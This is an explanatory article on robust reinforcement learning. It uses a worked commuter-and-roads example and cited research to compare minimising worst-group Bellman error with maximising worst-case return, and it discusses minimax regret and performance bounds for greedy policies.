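# Worst-case Bellman error and worst-case reward in robust reinforcement learning

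## Value estimates, policies and two kinds of worst case

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers normally train an agent under one set of conditions, often in a simulator, and then deploy it under another. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce agents that still perform well after the change. The change that matters here is in the rewards. An action that earned a high reward in training may earn less at deployment, and the designer has only a list of conditions that might hold and cannot know which will.

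Many agents choose actions using a value function, a table or neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action. They take the action with the highest estimate. A designer who wants robustness can require either that these estimates stay accurate in the worst conditions or that the agent's reward stays high in the worst conditions. Machine learning has well-tried tools for keeping predictions accurate. Whether accurate predictions also secure the reward is a mathematical question, and stating it requires some definitions.

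### States, returns and action values

The usual model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At every step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with a probability P(s′ | s, a) that depends on nothing earlier than s and a. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of the actions. What a policy earns over an episode is its return, the sum of the rewards, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

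G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a commuter driving home on a Friday evening. Each state consists of the stage of the trip and what the commuter knows about weather and traffic, and the rewards are the minutes each leg takes. We negate the minutes, so that a higher reward is better, and don't discount them. The trip in the chapter lasts 43 minutes, so its return is −43.

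Now give the commuter a choice that the chapter does not, between the highway and a back road. To compare them he needs the action value, the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[ G | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

Here E stands for the expected value, the average over chance. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state:

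π(s) = the action a for which Q(s,a) is largest

Acting greedily on the true action values of the best policy is optimal, as Lee and Yang (2026) recall in the preliminaries of *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*. When the estimates are imperfect, only their order affects the greedy choice. A commuter who underestimates both travel times by ten minutes still picks the faster route, but errors of one minute in opposite directions can make the commuter pick the slower one.

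### The Bellman error and its sampled form

Nobody can look up true action values, so learning methods rely on a consistency condition. The forecast on leaving the office should equal the expected length of the first leg plus the forecast at the end of it. This is the Bellman equation, in which a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′,a′) ]

The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides when an estimate takes the place of the true values:

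ε(s,a) = Q(s,a) − E[ r + γ Q(s′,a′) ]

An agent rarely knows the expectation on the right, but it does see individual steps. The gap on a single step is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = Q(s,a) − ( r + γ Q(s′,a′) )

The commuter leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later he reaches his car, sees rain and expects another 35 minutes. In rewards, the first estimate was −30 and the new one is −5 − 35 = −40, so the TD error is 10, meaning the office forecast was ten minutes too optimistic compared with the forecast at the car. The errors on the remaining legs are −5, 5, 3 and 0. All five add up to 13, the difference between the 30 minutes he expected and the 43 he needed. Because each error compares one forecast with the next, the commuter can correct his forecasts before he gets home.

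Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, set out how these quantities relate. The Bellman error is the average TD error for a state and action, and it is zero for every state and action if and only if the value function is exactly right. This equivalence is the main reason to use the Bellman error as a training objective, since an engineer can estimate the error from data without knowing the true values. However, the average of the squared TD errors equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of r + γ Q(s′,a′), so erratic rewards raise this average even where the value estimate is perfect.

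All of this describes a fixed policy. To find the best policy, Q-learning methods replace the next action a given policy would take with the most valuable one, so the right-hand side becomes E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]. Lee and Yang call the resulting gap between the two sides the control Bellman residual. This is the relevant Bellman error when an agent trains a value function and then acts greedily on it.

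### Groups of conditions

Suppose the commuter must choose a routine before he learns whether the city will start roadworks on the highway. There are two groups, "clear" and "roadworks", each with its own distribution of rewards. In general there are m groups, and the conditions at deployment may be any one of them or a blend in which group g has weight q(g). No blend can have a lower expected reward than the worst group, because its expected reward is a weighted average of the groups' expected rewards. To find a policy's lowest expected reward, a designer therefore has to check only the m groups.

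The policy cannot use the group's label as an input. If it could, the problem would split into m ordinary problems, with a separate routine for each state of the highway.

The standard tool for such a list of groups comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss small, the loss being a penalty for wrong predictions. Group DRO picks the parameters that make the loss small in whichever group it is largest:

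min over θ of max over g of E[ loss(θ) in group g ]

The training algorithm keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. It then updates the model on each example in proportion to its group's weight. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

In one of their tests, Waterbirds, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land, so a network can score well on average by using the background. After Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, ordinary training reached 97.0% accuracy on average but 63.7% in the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5% on average and 91.4% in the worst group. Group DRO also raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9% on a test with celebrity faces, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on a test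 of logical relations between sentences.

These gains depended on a strong penalty on large parameters or on stopping training early. Without either, a large network can fit every training picture, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and the two objectives no longer differ. With default settings, both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group on the faces.

### Why the loss is the right target for a classifier

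A bird classifier's worst-group loss measures almost exactly what its user cares about, because the user wants the predictions themselves. A high loss on waterbirds against land backgrounds means wrong answers about those birds, and those wrong answers are the harm.

A value function is a means to what its user wants. A commuter wants to get home early, and his forecasts of travel time only help him choose a road. If he forecasts a terrible drive correctly to the minute, his Bellman error is zero, but the drive is still terrible. The squared error also ignores direction, so arriving ten minutes earlier than forecast counts as much as arriving ten minutes later.

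Groups of rewards also conflict in a way that groups of photographs do not. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, so one network can be right about every group. But if the highway takes 30 minutes when clear and 50 with roadworks, no single value for "take the highway" is right in both cases. Whenever expected rewards differ between groups, some error must remain in at least one group, and the objective determines how the error is distributed. With a single group, the Bellman error can in principle go to zero, and the greedy policy is then optimal, which explains much of the recipe's appeal.

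Another difference is that a policy affects which states come next, while a classifier has no influence on which birds it is given. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, name this influence as what separates sequential problems from one-off decisions. Because of it, the average error over the states in a dataset may be a poor guide to the error in the states that a new policy will reach.

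### Three goals that look alike

The highway figures are enough to pull apart three things that people may mean by a robust value or a robust policy.

One is a value estimate whose error is small in every group. For a one-leg trip on the highway, the best such estimate is −40, which is off by ten minutes with or without roadworks. Any other estimate has a larger error in one of the two conditions. At −45, for instance, the error is 5 minutes with roadworks and 15 on a clear road, so the worst group for the loss is the clear road, even though the trip is shorter there.

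Another is a correct estimate of a policy's worst-case return, meaning its lowest return in any group. For the policy "always take the highway", this is −50. With a finite list of groups, it is simple to find by calculating the policy's return in each group and taking the lowest. With richer kinds of uncertainty, it can be hard to calculate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to models with uncertain transition probabilities, warns that evaluating even a fixed policy in its worst case may be computationally challenging.

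To choose a road, the commuter needs the maximin policy, the one with the highest worst-case return. Neither number identifies that policy, so he has to compare policies to find it. It may have to choose between roads at random, because when two roads do badly in different conditions, a mixture of them can have a better worst-case return than either road alone.

Write L(Q,g) for the mean squared Bellman error of the value function Q in group g, and J(π,g) for the expected return of the policy π in that group. The small-error estimate and the maximin policy then solve these two problems:

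| | Smallest worst-group Bellman error | Highest worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | min over Q of max over g of L(Q,g) | max over π of min over g of J(π,g) |
| What one searches for | a value function | a policy |
| Which group is worst | the one where the predictions miss by most, in either direction | the one where the policy earns least |

The left-hand problem is group DRO with the squared Bellman error as its loss. The right-hand problem keeps the groups but drops the prediction loss. Xu and colleagues study a problem of the second kind with data from several hospitals. They treat each hospital as a group with its own MDP and measure a policy's performance there by its expected return. They seek the policy with the highest worst-case return over a set of models that contains every hospital's MDP and some combinations of them. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational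 Data* (2026) also replaces the prediction loss, but for single treatment decisions. It takes its groups from the work on supervised losses and scores a policy by its worst-case advantage, which measures how well the policy's choices of whom to treat match the effects of treatment.

Published terminology does not always distinguish these problems. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) trains on what it calls the "worst-case squared TD error". Its loss uses the lowest next-state value that the uncertainty allows in the target, then squares the difference. This robust target is meant to estimate a worst-case return. Group DRO squares first and then finds the worst group. Both losses could fairly be given the same name, but the trained values mean something different when the worst case is taken outside the square instead of inside it.

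### The claim and three answers to it

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) encountered this issue while studying how to assign sorting chutes in Amazon's robotic warehouses. They write down the left-hand problem in the table, taking the next-state value from a periodically refreshed copy of the network, a common way to keep training stable. They then reject this formulation because making the worst-case Bellman error small "does not necessarily lead to a policy that is optimal under worst-case rewards".

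The word "necessarily" makes this a modest claim. One counterexample would establish it, and the recipe may still work under some conditions. The phrase "worst-case rewards" is less clear. It could mean the lowest reward for each state and action separately, or the lowest return of a whole policy when one group holds throughout. These can differ over several steps, because the group that is worst for one step need not be worst for the next.

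A designer who takes the claim seriously has three options. The first is to keep minimising the Bellman error and look for conditions under which the greedy policy is good enough. Lee and Yang give a reason to do this, since the method can still find a meaningful solution when approximate value functions mean that dynamic programming, the standard alternative, is no longer guaranteed to converge. The second is to change the target, as Liu and colleagues do, so that the value function learns from the lowest expected reward among the groups. The third is to optimise the return directly. In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) compared this with minimising the Bellman error in randomly generated MDPs that each had only one set of conditions, and found that even there the Bellman error was generally a bad proxy for the return.

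## An example in which the two objectives choose different actions

An example with a single decision shows that a small worst-group Bellman error need not produce the best worst-case policy. Suppose the commuter can take one of three roads, A, B or C, and his reward is the number of minutes he saves compared with taking the bus. The city will dig up either road C (group 1) or road A (group 2), and he has to choose before he learns which. Road B is slow, but the roadworks don't affect it.

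| | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in group 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward in group 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Q with the smallest worst-group error | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The trip ends after one choice, so there is no next state to value, and the Bellman error of a road is just its estimate minus its expected reward. The sum of the squared errors in each group is:

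L(Q,1) = (Q(A) − 10)² + (Q(B) − 4)² + (Q(C) − 0)²

L(Q,2) = (Q(A) − 0)² + (Q(B) − 4)² + (Q(C) − 9)²

These sums are three times the mean squared errors, so the Q that minimises the larger sum also minimises the larger mean squared error. If we treat Q and the two rows of rewards as points in space, each sum is the squared distance from Q to one of the reward points. The squared distance between the two reward points is 10² + 0² + 9² = 181. The larger of Q's distances to them is smallest at their midpoint, Q = (5, 4, 4.5), where the sum of squared errors is 181/4 = 45.25 in both groups.

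The greedy policy on this Q takes road A, which saves nothing if the city digs it up. Road B would have saved 4 minutes in either case. Better training could not have prevented this choice, because the commuter knows both sets of rewards exactly, his table can hold any estimate, and (5, 4, 4.5) exactly solves the problem he set himself.

He can do better still by choosing randomly between A and C. If he takes A with probability p and C otherwise, he saves an average of 10p minutes in group 1 and 9(1 − p) in group 2. Both averages equal 90/19, or about 4.74, when p = 9/19. No policy has a higher worst-group average. If group 1 has weight 9/19 and group 2 has weight 10/19, A and C each save a weighted average of 90/19 minutes and B saves 4. No policy's weighted average can therefore exceed 90/19, and its worst-group average cannot exceed its weighted average. The 4.74 is an average over the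 random choice. On any given morning the commuter saves 10 minutes, 9 or none, so someone who dislikes that gamble may prefer B, which always saves 4.

Road A is therefore the wrong choice whether the "worst-case rewards" in the claim by Liu and colleagues are each action's lowest reward, which makes B the best choice, or a whole policy's lowest expected return, which makes the mixture of A and C the best choice.

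### Each objective has its own worst mixture

Both problems are games between a designer and an imaginary opponent. The opponent puts weight q on group 1 and 1 − q on group 2, choosing q to make the designer do as badly as possible. A saddle point is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. To find the opponent's choice, we compute the designer's best result against each known q, then find the q that makes this result worst.

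For prediction, the best estimate against a known q is the weighted average of the two rows of rewards. The squared error that remains is

E(q) = 181 q (1 − q)

which is largest at q = 1/2. For returns, the best reply is the road with the highest average reward, and it earns

V(q) = max( 10q, 4, 9(1 − q) )

which is smallest at q = 9/19, or about 0.474. So the first opponent picks the blend in which the rewards vary most, because no single estimate can then fit them well. The second picks the blend in which even the best road earns little. The two weights are close here, but A is the greedy choice for every q above 9/19, and the error-minimising weight lies just above it.

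Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a general version of this result. For any loss function, they define the entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss achievable by a decision-maker who knows the distribution. Under broad conditions, the distribution with the highest entropy in a convex set has a best reply that is also the minimax decision. With squared error as the loss, the entropy is the variance of the blend, and with negative reward as the loss, it is minus the best attainable return. These two quantities need not be highest at the same blend.

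By the theorem, at least one best reply is minimax, but others may not be. At q = 9/19 the averaged rewards are (4.74, 4, 4.74), so A and C tie. Always taking A still guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues choose evenly among tied actions, which would guarantee 4.5 here. Only odds of 9 to 10 guarantee 4.74, and the value estimates don't contain those odds. A designer who had found the right weights would still have to solve for the policy.

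No other weights would lead the greedy policy to road B either. B's average reward is 4 in every blend of the groups, while the better of A and C always averages at least 4.74. Yet B is the best choice for a commuter who won't pick a road at random. A greedy policy can only find actions that are best in some blend, so it can miss a safe compromise like B.

The same averaging makes the fit respond as much to good conditions as to bad ones. If road A saved 20 minutes in group 1 instead of 10, its estimate would rise from 5 to 10, although its lowest reward would still be 0. With more than two groups, the fit can depend more on good conditions than on bad ones. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression in groups whose inputs have the same covariance. It shows that, if noise is ignored, the fit with the smallest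 worst-group error is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that contains every group's own best fit. In the road example, with equal weight on each road, the ellipsoid is a ball around the reward points. A group with unusually high rewards can lie on the edge of this ball and help determine its centre, even if it is never the worst case for any policy.

The averaging also occurs with neural networks. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that if the groups' losses are differentiable, every local minimum of the worst-group loss is a stationary point of the average loss on some fixed mixture of the groups. In theory, this stationary point can be a maximum of the average loss, but they consider that unlikely in large networks. They conclude that, in practice, an efficient group DRO algorithm differs little from ordinary training on well-chosen group proportions.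 For a value network, this means that greedy choices after group DRO are roughly those of an agent trained on one particular mixture of conditions.

### A loss that every action shares

Suppose a storm adds 100 minutes to the trip on every road in group 2. The rewards in group 2 fall to (−100, −96, −91), and those in group 1 stay at (10, 4, 0). Group 2 is now the worst case for every policy, so the maximin policy takes the best road in group 2, which is C, with a reward of −91. The fitted Q falls by 50 for every road, to (−45, −46, −45.5). Road A still has the highest fitted Q, but its worst-case reward is −100.

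*Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (Sanabria, 2026) analyses this effect for planners who must place ambulances or vehicles before a disruption. Once a cost that all plans share exceeds a threshold, the conditions with the highest shared cost become the worst case for every plan. If one set of conditions has the highest shared cost, minimising the worst-case total cost means choosing the best plan for those conditions, as if they were certain to occur. In the road example, the threshold is 9 minutes, the largest amount by which any road does better in group 2 than in group 1.

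Sanabria considers this a fault of the worst-case criterion, because a cost that no plan can avoid can change which plan is chosen. The alternative is regret, the amount by which a choice does worse than the best choice under the same conditions. In one of the paper's examples, one plan costs 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and a rival plan costs 1 and 101. The first plan is better under the worst-case criterion, since its highest cost is 2 and the rival's is 101. Adding 1,000 to both plans' costs in the first state changes their worst cases to 1,002 and 1,001, so the rival is now better by 1. The worst-case regret of the chosen plan rises from 1 to 100.

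The storm also leaves each road's regret unchanged. Worst-case regret is 9 for road A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so the greedy choice, A, is slightly better on this measure than the maximin choice, C. When there are two roads and each is better in one group, the midpoint favours the road with the larger lead, and that lead is the regret of having taken the other road. The greedy choice therefore minimises worst-case regret among the single roads when there are two roads and two groups. This need not hold with three roads. Here B has the lowest worst-case regret, but the midpoint ranks it last.

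Researchers have long disagreed about whether maximin makes the right choice in cases like the storm. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) analyzes decision criteria by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom, column linearity, requires a choice to stay the same when every payoff in one state shifts by the same amount. An average with fixed weights satisfies this axiom, but maximin does not, as the storm shows. Puppe and Schlag (2006) address the objection that maximin considers only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They find that maximin is still the only criterion that satisfies Milnor's axioms for it when the payoffs attainable in different states overlap. If some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, a criterion that ignores those states also satisfies the axioms. The storm creates such a case, because every reward in group 2 is now below every reward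 in group 1. A commuter who would miss his flight at −100 but catch it at −91 still has good reason to take C.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare worst-case regret with worst-case reward as objectives for training a language model. They train on a learned estimate of what people prefer, allow for errors in that estimate, and score the results with a separate reward model. Optimising worst-case regret reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 0.79 for worst-case reward and 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods that do not allow for such errors. In their setting the error can fall on any response the model might give, a much larger set of possibilities than a short list of groups. The result shows that worst-case reward can be too pessimistic a goal, but not that maximin fails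 with a few well-chosen groups.

### Noise in one group

In another version of the example, the expected rewards are the original ones, but travel times in group 2 vary from day to day, so the reward on each road there has a standard deviation of 8. Every policy's expected return and the exact Bellman error are unchanged. But a designer who trains on individual trips minimises squared TD errors, whose average includes the variance of the rewards. The loss in group 2 therefore rises by 3 × 64 = 192, whatever the estimate.

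The estimate that fits group 2 best, Q = (0, 4, 9), now has a loss of 192 in group 2 and 181 in group 1. Group 2 is the worst group, and any other estimate would increase its loss, so training fits group 2 alone. The greedy policy takes road C, whose worst-case reward is 0.

Much less noise is enough to change the greedy choice. If the noise adds N to the loss in group 2, with N below 181, the saddle point puts this weight on group 1:

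q = ½ (1 − N/181)

A standard deviation of 2 gives N = 12 and q of about 0.467, which is below 9/19. The fitted values are then about 4.67 for A and 4.80 for C, so the commuter switches roads even though no road has become better or worse on average.

Mo and colleagues show that, in linear regression, group DRO fits one group alone if that group's unexplained variance is at least as large as the loss its best fit would leave in every other group. In the road example, the corresponding comparison is between 192 and 181. Słowik and Bottou give a practical example with a group of pictures from bad cameras. The loss on those pictures is always high, so using the simple worst-group objective amounts to training for them alone, even if small gains on them cause large drops in performance elsewhere.

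*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) uses two distributions to show the effect of noise. The first always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The learner must choose between two estimates of the mean, 0.3 and 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

| | Estimate 0.3 | Estimate 0.6 |
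|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, first distribution | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Expected loss, second distribution | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst-case loss is lower, even though 0.3 is within 0.2 of both means and 0.6 misses the first by 0.5. Each estimate's loss on the second distribution includes 0.25 from the variance of a coin toss, which no estimate can reduce. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising worst-case regret instead, where regret is a model's loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on it. This subtraction removes the noise from the comparison. In their Proposition 1, the worst-case regret is 0.21 for DRO and 0.03 for minimax regret. They point out that Antos and colleagues made a similar correction to the Bellman error in 2008, when they removed the residual variance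 to learn from recorded data.

They also give a case in which DRO chooses better. There are three models and two distributions, and ε is a very small number:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, first distribution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + ε |
| Loss, second distribution | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Model 2 has a regret of 0.5 on both distributions. Model 3 has a regret of 0.5 + ε on the first and none on the second, so minimax regret picks model 2 by a margin of ε. DRO picks model 3, which is only slightly worse than model 2 on the first distribution and has less than half its loss on the second. Model 1 causes the problem with minimax regret. It does perfectly on the first distribution, so regret there is measured against a result that neither of the other models can approach, yet it fails completely on the second. Agarwal and Zhang note that overfitting could produce models like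 model 1 in practice.

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem with noise and reduced the computation the remedy needs. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) finds the same weakness in estimates of treatment effects from several sites, where minimising the worst-case squared error can overfit to a few noisy sites. The original algorithm for the remedy had to solve a full training problem at every iteration. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, instead estimate each group's lowest loss while they train the shared model, and prove that the error falls at a nearly optimal rate. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, reduce the computation needed to handle many groups. They also show that, with squared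 loss, minimising worst-case regret is the same as minimising the worst-case distance to the true conditional mean, provided the model class contains that mean.

*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies regression when the data distribution at deployment can be anything within a set distance of the training distribution. When a model predicts many quantities at once, DRO's worst-case regret can exceed the best attainable by a factor that grows with the dimensions of the problem, while minimax regret stays within a constant factor of the best. When the number of predicted quantities is bounded, DRO also stays within a constant factor, so minimax regret improves on it by at most a constant factor.

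This work improves the commuter's forecast but doesn't change his decision. Subtracting the unavoidable 192 from the loss in group 2 brings the fit back to (5, 4, 4.5), so the greedy policy chooses road A again. Regret in the loss measures how much worse an estimate predicts than the best estimate would. To limit his regret in minutes, the commuter has to compare roads or policies directly, as Wang and colleagues do with responses.

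### When the two objectives agree

The conflict disappears if one action is best in every group. That action guarantees at least as much reward as any policy, because no policy earns more in any group. It also has the highest average reward in every blend, so an estimate that averages the groups with the same weights for every action ranks it first. One action is best in every group if the groups differ only by a gain or loss shared by all actions, as when a storm adds the same delay to every road and there are no roadworks. The same is true if each action's reward varies between groups by less than half the best action's lead over its nearest rival. The result extends to several steps if the groups share their transition probabilities and differ only in rewards. A policy's return in a blend is then the weighted average of its returns in the groups, so a policy that is best in every group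 is best in every blend.

The recipe can also give the maximin choice by coincidence. If the storm strikes in group 1 instead of group 2, the rewards there become (−90, −96, −100). Group 1 is then the worst case for every policy, and its best road is A, which the fitted Q still ranks first. The choices match only because the road with the highest average is also the best one in the storm.

Even when one action is best in every group, minimizing the worst-group error can lead to a different action if the data cover the actions unevenly. Suppose that in the first of two new groups, road A saves 10 minutes and road B saves 8, while in the second they save 2 and 0, so A is better by 2 minutes in both. Suppose also that 90% of the recorded trips in the first group used road B, and 90% of those in the second used road A. If each squared error is weighted by its share of the group's trips, the smallest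 worst-group error is 5.76, at Q(A) = 2.8 and Q(B) = 7.2. The greedy policy therefore takes B, because most records of A come from the group where both roads save less time. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Giving the two roads equal weight within each group changes the estimates to 6 for A and 4 for B, so the greedy policy takes A.

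## The case for minimising Bellman error, and where its guarantees stop

The commuter in the three-roads example minimised his worst-group error exactly but still chose a road that might save him nothing. Even so, a theorem supports minimising Bellman error. In a single environment, if the error is small at every state and action, the greedy policy is close to optimal. This result extends to any number of groups, but groups with conflicting rewards prevent the error from becoming small.

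### From a small error to a high return

Suppose that in one environment the Bellman error is at most ε, in either direction, at every state and action. The greedy policy's expected return then falls short of the best possible return by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

The proof takes a few lines. Write V(s) for the highest estimate in state s. The greedy policy takes the action with this estimate, which exceeds its target by at most ε:

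V(s) ≤ E[ r + γ V(s′) ] + ε  (greedy policy)

The same inequality bounds V(s′), then the value of the state after it, and so on. The rewards add up to the greedy policy's return, and the errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). So V(s) is at most the greedy policy's return plus ε/(1 − γ).

Any other policy takes actions whose estimates are no higher than V(s), and each estimate falls short of its target by at most ε:

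V(s) ≥ E[ r + γ V(s′) ] − ε  (any policy)

By the same steps, V(s) is at least that policy's return minus ε/(1 − γ). Together, the two results show that no policy's return can exceed the greedy policy's by more than 2ε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this bound is 200ε, and an agent's loss can come close to it. Suppose an agent chooses once between two loops and then stays in the chosen loop for ever. The left loop gives no reward, so its true value is 0. The right loop gives a reward of 1.99 per step, so its true value is 1.99/0.01 = 199. The agent estimates 100 for the left loop and 99 for the right. The Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 on the left and 99 − (1.99 + 0.99 × 99) = −1 on the right, so ε = 1. At the moment of choice, estimates of 99 for "left" and 98.01 for "right" have zero Bellman error given these values. The greedy agent therefore goes left and gets no reward, losing 0.99 × 199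 = 197.01 against a bound of 200.

An older bound has the same form but uses distance from the optimal values instead of Bellman error. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if every estimate is within ε of the true optimal action value. A designer cannot measure that distance, and a Bellman error of ε only guarantees that it is at most ε/(1 − γ). Substituting this into their bound gives 2ε/(1 − γ)², which at γ = 0.99 is 100 times weaker than the bound proved directly from Bellman error. Williams and Baird (1994), in *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*, worked on tighter bounds of this type. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended the analysis to tasks judged by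 their worst outcome.

Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little return and still fail at its task. If the task's only purpose is to reach a distant goal, heavy discounting can make the return of a policy that reaches the goal only slightly higher than that of a policy that never does.

Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, compares minimising the Bellman error with the simplest temporal-difference method for estimating a fixed policy's value as a weighted sum of features. Minimising the Bellman error has a performance guarantee, while the temporal-difference method has none in general. Each method does better than the other in some of Scherrer's examples.

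### Several groups, and a floor under the error

Now suppose that the error is at most ε at every state and action in every group. The proof applies to each group separately, so for the greedy policy π, any other policy π′ and any group g,

J(π′,g) ≤ J(π,g) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

Let π′ be the maximin policy and g the group in which the greedy policy earns least. The left-hand side is then at least the maximin value, and J(π,g) is the greedy policy's worst-case return. That return is therefore within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best worst-case return that any policy, including a randomised one, can achieve. The bound holds even if the groups differ in their transitions as well as their rewards.

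This is the best argument for the recipe, and it gives a stronger guarantee than the designer asked for. The greedy policy is close to optimal in every group, so its worst-case regret is also at most 2ε/(1 − γ). When the best actions for different groups conflict strongly, no policy can be close to optimal in all of them, so ε must be large.

How large is easy to calculate if the groups share their transitions. Write R(s,a,g) for the expected reward in group g. The Bellman error in that group is

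Q(s,a) − R(s,a,g) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

Only the reward changes from group to group. The errors in two groups therefore differ by exactly as much as the rewards do, and they cannot both be smaller than half that difference. If D is the largest difference between two groups' rewards for any state and action, then

ε ≥ D/2

A designer can reach this floor by replacing every reward with the midpoint between its highest and lowest values across the groups, then solving the resulting problem exactly. More training, data or network capacity cannot bring the error below it. The best guarantee the bound can give is therefore D/(1 − γ).

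For the three roads, D is 10, because road A saves 10 minutes in one group and none in the other. The commuter's fitted values reach the floor of 5. There is only one step, so discounting plays no part and the bound is 2 × 5 = 10. But no road has a worst-case reward below 0 and no policy has one above 4.74, so a bound of 10 does not rule out any policy. The bound is more informative about regret, since road A's worst-case regret is 9.

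A much cruder method, finding the best policy for any one group and ignoring the rest, has the same guarantee for worst-case returns. Moving to another group changes the reward by at most D per step, so it lowers the policy's return by at most D/(1 − γ). No policy earns more in the chosen group, so no policy's worst-case return can be higher than this policy's return there. Its worst-case return is therefore within D/(1 − γ) of the maximin value, and training on all the groups instead of one does not improve this guarantee. It does improve the guarantee on regret, because the same argument bounds the one-group policy's regret only by 2D/(1 − γ).

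A large bound doesn't mean the greedy policy is bad. If a storm adds 100 minutes to every road in one group and there are no roadworks, the floor is 50 and the bound is 100. The same road is still best in both groups, and the greedy policy takes it.

A better test compares the error with the gaps between the estimates. Every estimate lies within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimal action value in every group. If the highest estimate in each state exceeds the next by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), the action with the highest estimate is best in every group, and the greedy policy is a maximin policy. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards that differ between groups by at most 0.2, ε can be as low as 0.1, in which case a gap of more than 2 is enough. With a small table of values and known groups, a designer can check this condition after training.

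### When the largest error is the right target

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that agents should minimise the largest Bellman error over all states instead of the average. They study attacks on what the agent observes, such as changing every pixel of a game screen by up to 1/255 of its range while leaving the game itself unchanged. They want a policy with the highest return from every state under the strongest such attack. Earlier work had shown that this policy may not exist.

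They assume that small perturbations never change the best action, so the best action for the altered screen is also the best action for the real one. An agent with the optimal policy for the ordinary game then takes the same actions with or without the attack, and earns the same return. No policy can earn more than that under attack, because the attacked agent is still playing the ordinary game. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore also the most robust one, and robustness need not reduce performance.

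This assumption removes the conflict that groups of rewards create. The best action is the same for all the altered screens, as it is for all the rewards in a group when the recipe succeeds. There is also only one reward function, so some value function has no Bellman error and the floor is zero. In training, many versions of a screen share one target, and a network can fit them all by treating similar screens alike. With groups of rewards, a single screen has several targets, and no estimate can match more than one of them.

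To support the assumption, Li and colleagues prove that if the optimal action values are continuous almost everywhere, any exceptions lie close to states where two actions tie for best or where the values jump. They consider such states very rare in complex tasks. Taken literally, the assumption is still strong. In a connected state space, a chain of small perturbations links any two states, so the assumption can hold everywhere only if the same actions are best everywhere. It is more plausible for video games, where two different screens usually differ by far more than 1/255 in some pixel. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the assumption with a limit on the attacker, who may only use screens with the same best action as the real one.

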